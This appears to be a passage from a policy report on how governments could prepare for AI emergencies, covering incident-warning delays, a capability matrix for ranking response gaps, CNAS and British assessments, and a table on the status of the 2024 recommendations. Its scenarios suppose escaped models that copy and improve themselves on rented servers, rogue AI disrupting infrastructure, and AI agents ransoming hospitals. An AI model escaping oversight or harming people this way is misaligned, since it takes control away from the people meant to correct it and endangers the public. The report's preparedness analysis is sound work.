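A sceptic could say that none of this has much to do with a catastrophe. The companies cooperated, the models did not try to hide from people searching for them, and nobody had to decide whether to cut off a hospital. The sceptic could add that officials who believed thousands of lives were at risk would check an inbox more than once a day. Some evidence supports this view, since OpenAI took two days to come forward about its worst incident and at least 29 to report a milder one.

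But severity can only speed up a response once somebody knows about the incident. OpenAI took eight days to find even its worst one, and a warning of a catastrophe would have reached the Australian inbox the same way, at 2:42 on a Thursday morning, among the hoaxes. Small incidents are a fair test of logs, on-call staff and contact lists, because a large incident would pass through the same ones. They are a much poorer test of later steps, such as forcing an unwilling company to stop a model or persuading a hostile government to search its data centres. Nobody in these cases had to do either, so handling small incidents like the visa forms well would be no reason to trust the plans for those steps.

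Companies are preparing for the larger kind of event on their own. In October, Axios described planning for a rogue AI that disrupts banks, telecommunications, or power and water supplies, according to Tom's Hardware. The planners expect that Congress would then try to slow or stop AI development, and that this would be difficult. OpenAI says it does not treat its scenarios as inevitable. Companies are sensible to think about the politics, but they also have an interest in how Congress reacts.

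OpenAI published its public reporting framework on 16 September with six reports of misbehaving models. It had known about the Australian breach for at least five weeks but did not include it, because cases that affect outsiders go through a slower process. The framework therefore cannot replace a plan to warn victims. Officials could ask each developer for the page of its crisis plan that covers the first hour after discovery, and then call the government numbers on it.

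## Comparing the gaps and deciding what to fix first

Planners who have tested detection, escalation, prevention and response will find more gaps than they can afford to close. The gaps are also hard to compare, because an agency can close one with a weekend duty rota, while another needs a new generation of chips. Without a method for choosing, officials tend to fix whatever went wrong most recently.

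The simplest method is to count how many scenarios call for each missing capability. Mengesha and colleagues published a more careful version, with a small pilot, in August 2026.

### The capability matrix

They list government capabilities along one side of a table and scenarios along the other, and rate every pairing. A capability is a function applied to a target, such as "contain" applied to computing power. The target matters because containing a cloud provider's machines takes different powers and skills from containing a model that people have already downloaded. Their full list has 65 capabilities.

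Raters answer three yes-or-no questions and then give two scores from 1 to 3:

- **Applicable (A):** Does the scenario create a need for this capability? If not, raters leave the rest blank.
- **Deployable (D):** Could a competent government use it in time without having prepared?
- **Necessary (N):** Would the response fail without it because nothing else could take its place?
- **Effectiveness (E):** A 1 means no noticeable difference, a 2 means partial help, and a 3 means that it changes the course of the crisis.
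- **Side effects (X):** A 1 means that the action costs only money and effort. A 3 means that it does harm lasting for years, or harms people whom the original threat hardly endangered.

Each scenario also has a severity (S) of 1 for a national crisis, 2 for a global catastrophe or 3 for a threat to humanity's survival.

The answers depend on when officials act, so raters first have to choose a point in the scenario to judge from. They choose the earliest point at which the action is needed, a well-meaning government would know this and agree to act, and the action could reach its target. In the rented-server case, the server needs to be disconnected as soon as the model copies itself, but officials learn this only when the developer calls. Raters therefore judge effectiveness, necessity and side effects from the time of the call.

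When assessing deployability, they allow an unprepared government more time, until further delay would make the action less effective or more harmful. If the model would copy itself again after 12 hours, officials would have those 12 hours to find the right people, law and phone number.

### Turning ratings into a ranking

The ratings don't produce a ranking until somebody decides what the government wants to achieve. Mengesha and colleagues write each aim as a rule. A capability's score is the share of scenarios in which its ratings satisfy the rule:

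score(c) = |{s : capability c satisfies the rule in scenario s}| ÷ number of scenarios

| Rule | Conditions | What it looks for |
|---|---|---|
| No-regret | A = 1, E ≥ 2, X ≤ 2 | Help in many futures without severe side effects |
| Decisive-only | E = 3, X ≤ 2 | Actions that change the outcome |
| Do-no-harm | E ≥ 2, X = 1 | Help that costs only money and effort |
| Load-bearing | N = 1, E ≥ 2 | Help that nothing else can replace |
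| Worst-case | N = 1, E ≥ 2, S = 3 | The same, in the most severe scenarios only |

For A and N, 1 means yes. Planners could instead average the ratings, but then a very effective action could score well despite doing severe harm. None of the rules include deployability. Once the government has decided it wants a capability, deployability shows whether it has to build that capability in advance.

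The paper gives two versions of the worst-case rule. One footnote requires S = 3, while another, which calls the rule "insurance", requires only S ≥ 2 and so includes global catastrophes. The choice can change the result, as a small example with invented ratings shows.

| Scenario | S | Capability | A | D | N | E | X | No-regret? | Worst-case (S = 3)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI agents hold hospitals to ransom | 1 | Coordinate agencies | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | Yes | No |
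| | | Cut off rented computers | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 | No | No |
| A faulty AI-written update disables hundreds of companies | 1 | Coordinate agencies | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | Yes | No |
| | | Cut off rented computers | 0 | – | – | – | – | No | No |
| A terrorist designs a virus with a downloaded model | 2 | Coordinate agencies | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | Yes | No |
| | | Cut off rented computers | 0 | – | – | – | – | No | No |
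| An escaped model improves itself on rented computers | 3 | Coordinate agencies | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | Yes | No |
| | | Cut off rented computers | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 | Yes | Yes |

Under the no-regret rule, coordination scores 4 out of 4 and the cut-off scores 1 out of 4. Under the worst-case rule, the cut-off scores 1 and coordination scores 0. If the worst-case rule also counts global catastrophes, both score 1, because coordination is irreplaceable in the virus scenario.

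A single rating can matter just as much. In the last scenario, coordination is rated replaceable on the assumption that one agency can give the order alone. A rater who thought several agencies had to agree would rate it necessary, and the two capabilities would then tie under the stricter worst-case rule as well. This is a good reason to write down the argument for each rating before giving the number, as Mengesha and colleagues did.

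### What the pilot found

The team rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice. The full matrix of 65 capabilities and 28 scenarios has 1,820 pairings, which would require up to 9,100 judgements from a single rater. The team also tried using language models as raters, which could make it practical to complete the full matrix, but someone would first have to check the models' ratings against expert judgement.

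A government could not improvise 62% of the capabilities needed for loss of control, 57% for concentration of power, 38% for biological threats and 36% for cyber threats. This order is plausible because governments already have public health agencies and cyber response teams but have little practice in recapturing an AI model.

The chart's caption doesn't make clear whether the percentages are shares of the needed capabilities or of all the pairings. The paper states that the vast majority of cases required preparation, which fits the second reading better. In that case, the shares among needed capabilities would be higher than the chart shows.

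Some loss-of-control scenarios needed 12 of the 13 capabilities at once, meaning that each helped and had no substitute, while biological scenarios needed few. If this is right, a ranked list is a poor guide to preparing for loss of control, because a government that bought the top six items might still be unable to respond. If each of the 12 capabilities independently had a 90% chance of working, the chance that all of them worked would be about 28%.

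For loss of control, it therefore makes sense to close every gap in one scenario, such as the model on a rented server, before moving on to the next. For biological and cyber threats, it is more reasonable to buy the most widely useful capabilities first.

The team also compared the capabilities needed for global catastrophes with those needed for threats to humanity's survival. Nine of the 13 capabilities were useful in global catastrophes. The other four came up only in the most extreme scenarios, and all were forms of containment, applied to computing power, models, their deployment and infrastructure. A government that wanted to prepare for those scenarios would have a short list of capabilities to acquire.

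These numbers are not a sound basis for setting budgets. The same small team collected the scenarios and rated the capabilities, and the 52 it did not rate could include several that belong at the top. Where no government has acted before, a rating of effectiveness is an informed guess. The difference between threats may arise partly because a response to an epidemic is easier to imagine than a response to an escaped model. The worst-case results are based on only seven scenarios, and the chart of severe cases has no severity ratings for cyber threats. Mengesha and colleagues present the results as an illustration of the method and say they consider the ranking tentative.

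### Why coordination came first

Mobilising government institutions and acting jointly with other countries, both kinds of coordination, ranked highest under most of the rules. Mengesha and colleagues take this to suggest that a government could start work before it decides which rule it prefers.

The agreement between the rules is weaker evidence than it seems, because four of the five count an effectiveness of 2 as enough. A capability that helps a little in almost every scenario will therefore do well under all four unless it has bad side effects or a substitute. The decisive-only rule requires a 3, and using it changed the ranking substantially. Mobilising institutions met that rule in 4% of scenarios, while containing a model's deployment met it in 32%, the highest share of any capability.

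One of the rating conventions also inflates the rating for coordination. To avoid marking a capability down for someone else's failure, raters assume that whatever the capability depends on is missing and that whatever it hands work over to is in place. Coordination exists mainly to hand work over to other people, so raters judged it as if a team stood ready to disconnect the server. Where no such team exists, even well-run coordination will achieve much less.

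Coordination is still a sensible place to start because it is cheap and other evidence supports it. OpenAI's warning to Australia took nine days to get from a public inbox to the prime minister's office, and a named recipient could have shortened that without new technology. Mengesha and colleagues recommend two inexpensive steps: naming a lead institution for each kind of crisis, and checking which working relationships already exist with AI companies, their suppliers and regulators in allied countries.

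The second step may identify more contacts than planners expect. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight leading AI companies to use their systems on classified networks, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). A planner should find out whether any of those agreements includes a contact who can stop a model at night, since the contact may well be a sales manager without the authority to do so.

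### What a ranking leaves out

The matrix shows which capabilities a government would need, but not which it already has, what the others would cost or when to buy them. Chips that protect model weights, for example, take years to develop, so work on them may have to begin before work on a more valuable capability that takes a month.

In its November 2025 report, CNAS instead started with the administration's AI Action Plan and looked for gaps in three areas: knowing what AI systems can do, changing policy quickly, and responding to incidents. The second area is a useful addition to a list of emergency measures because officials may see a danger months ahead but need two or three years to change the rules. CNAS wanted a permanent group of agencies to keep policy playbooks for such cases and report to Congress every quarter.

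CNAS didn't rate or rank its nine main recommendations, but calculated the cost of one. It proposed $59.2 million a year for CAISI, which had received between $10 million and $20 million in fiscal year 2025. The money would pay for 100 staff at about $342,000 each, including overheads, with another $20 million for contracts, grants, events and travel, and $5 million for computing power. By comparison, Britain's AI Security Institute was due to get $88 million for fiscal year 2026.

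Even that budget might not attract the right people. CNAS assumed an average salary of $190,000, while OpenAI was offering $200,000 to $370,000, plus shares, for similar work. So a planner who rated "test a new model" as deployable because the money was available could be wrong.

CNAS also proposed an independent board to investigate serious AI incidents, which is easy to overlook in a crisis scenario because its work comes afterwards. The model was the Cyber Safety Review Board, which found in 2024 that avoidable errors at Microsoft had let Chinese hackers into American government email. That board completed only three major investigations. Its members worked part-time and could not compel companies to provide evidence, and the Trump administration dismissed them in early 2025. CNAS wanted the new board to have full-time members and subpoena powers. Such a board could have established the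 disputed dates after the incidents of 2026, which would have made every later rating better informed.

The British government has gone further in checking its existing capabilities. According to the Cabinet Office, the 2026 National Capabilities Assessment tested 23 response capabilities against the planning assumptions that officials derive from reasonable worst-case scenarios. For the first time, a dedicated team was assigned to challenge the results. A separate programme examines local emergency services and has helped departments find mismatches between local and national plans.

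The British assessment is probably a better test of actual preparedness than anything in the American material, because departments have to account for real capabilities. Its weakness comes at the start of the process, because departments would consider the power to stop an escaped model only if one of the worst cases called for it, and Britain classes AI as a chronic risk. Mengesha and colleagues nevertheless call the assessment the only existing British route to preparing for a sudden AI emergency, and note that no department has the job of working out what such an emergency would require. A parliamentary committee that examined the National Security Strategy found it similarly unclear which departments were responsible for national security more generally.

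The Cabinet Office is reviewing its risk method so that officials can consider several scenarios for each risk, with changes due from 2027. That would be a convenient time to add a few AI scenarios. Officials could use the matrix to list what those scenarios require, compare the list with the 23 capabilities, and treat any requirement the capabilities don't cover as a gap.

The results of the British assessment are internal, so outsiders can't tell which capabilities failed. Secrecy is defensible because a list of weaknesses could help an attacker. Mengesha and colleagues argue that a capable adversary could work out most of the gaps anyway, and that scenarios drawn from published sources are easy to share with allies. Their argument is convincing for the scenarios and for general gaps, such as the lack of a lead agency, but less so for details like the hours when nobody is on duty.

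Some gaps can't be closed without a new law, so their priority also depends on whether Congress can pass one. The podcast host Rob Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, expects any strong AI bill to face a presidential veto, which takes 67 senators and 290 representatives to override. He thinks both parties could agree to require companies to protect model weights from theft. He also sees signs of similar support for whistleblower protections and mandatory incident reporting, though these are less certain. CNAS had reported in November 2025 that a bipartisan whistleblower bill was stuck in committee. In the meantime, planners can focus on gaps that officials can close without new legislation.

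### The 2024 recommendations in December 2026

Wasil and colleagues ended their 2024 study with ten recommendations for the US government. None is fully in place, based on the public record. In the table below, "partly done" means that some part of the measure already exists, and "not done" includes measures that have only been planned or promised. Classified work could change some entries.

Preparedness plans are the most important item with no results so far. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a May 2026 presentation by NIST and CAISI staff, was still a sketch of the problem. The head of the Super Intelligence Force is now responsible for "plans for responding to SI-enabled threats", according to Mint's *How to ensure that AI disruption doesn’t leave workers behind*. Expertise is further along on paper. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial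 Intelligence* lists wider hiring of cybersecurity specialists among the tasks in the June executive order, with a deadline of 1 August.

The three recommendations marked "not done" are among the cheapest of the ten. Without waiting for Congress, officials could start interviewing staff at willing companies, put trained people on an existing hotline and write a first plan for one scenario. These measures also depend on each other, because a hotline operator who recognises an emergency needs a plan that lists whom to call. They are therefore a better starting point than several items that the government has already put more effort into.

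| Recommendation | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Regular interviews with developers' staff | Not done | The White House's June order covers voluntary access to models and gives nobody the job of interviewing staff |
| A hotline with AI security experts | Not done | Stan reported that a federal early-warning system was in preparation, but it is for companies |
| Auditors or inspectors inside companies | Partly done | Outside evaluators have worked with some developers, and iDNES.cz reports a promise of external auditors by the end of 2026, but there are no resident government inspectors |
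| An AI emergency preparedness office | Partly done | The Super Intelligence Force exists, but Hindustan Times describes a 120-day task and not a permanent office |
| More expertise and awareness of threats | Partly done | Lawmakers and officials have taken part in exercises and the president has ordered more hiring, but CISA has lost about a third of its staff |
| Preparedness plans with triggers | Not done | The Future Society says no federal plan covers a system that crosses a dangerous capability threshold |
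| Emergency drills | Partly done | CISA, the Army and House committees have held exercises, but apparently none about a model that escaped by itself |
| Protection of model weights | Partly done | California makes large developers publish their security measures, but Wiblin still lists a federal requirement as work for Congress |
| Clearer responsibilities for agencies | Partly done | National Law Review describes a new Justice Department contact point for the Force, but no agency has publicly received command of an AI emergency |
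| International coordination | Partly done | AI safety institutes have a network and iDNES.cz reports that Trump and Xi agreed on the need for safeguards, but the head of MI6 was still calling for crisis hotlines with China on 5 December |
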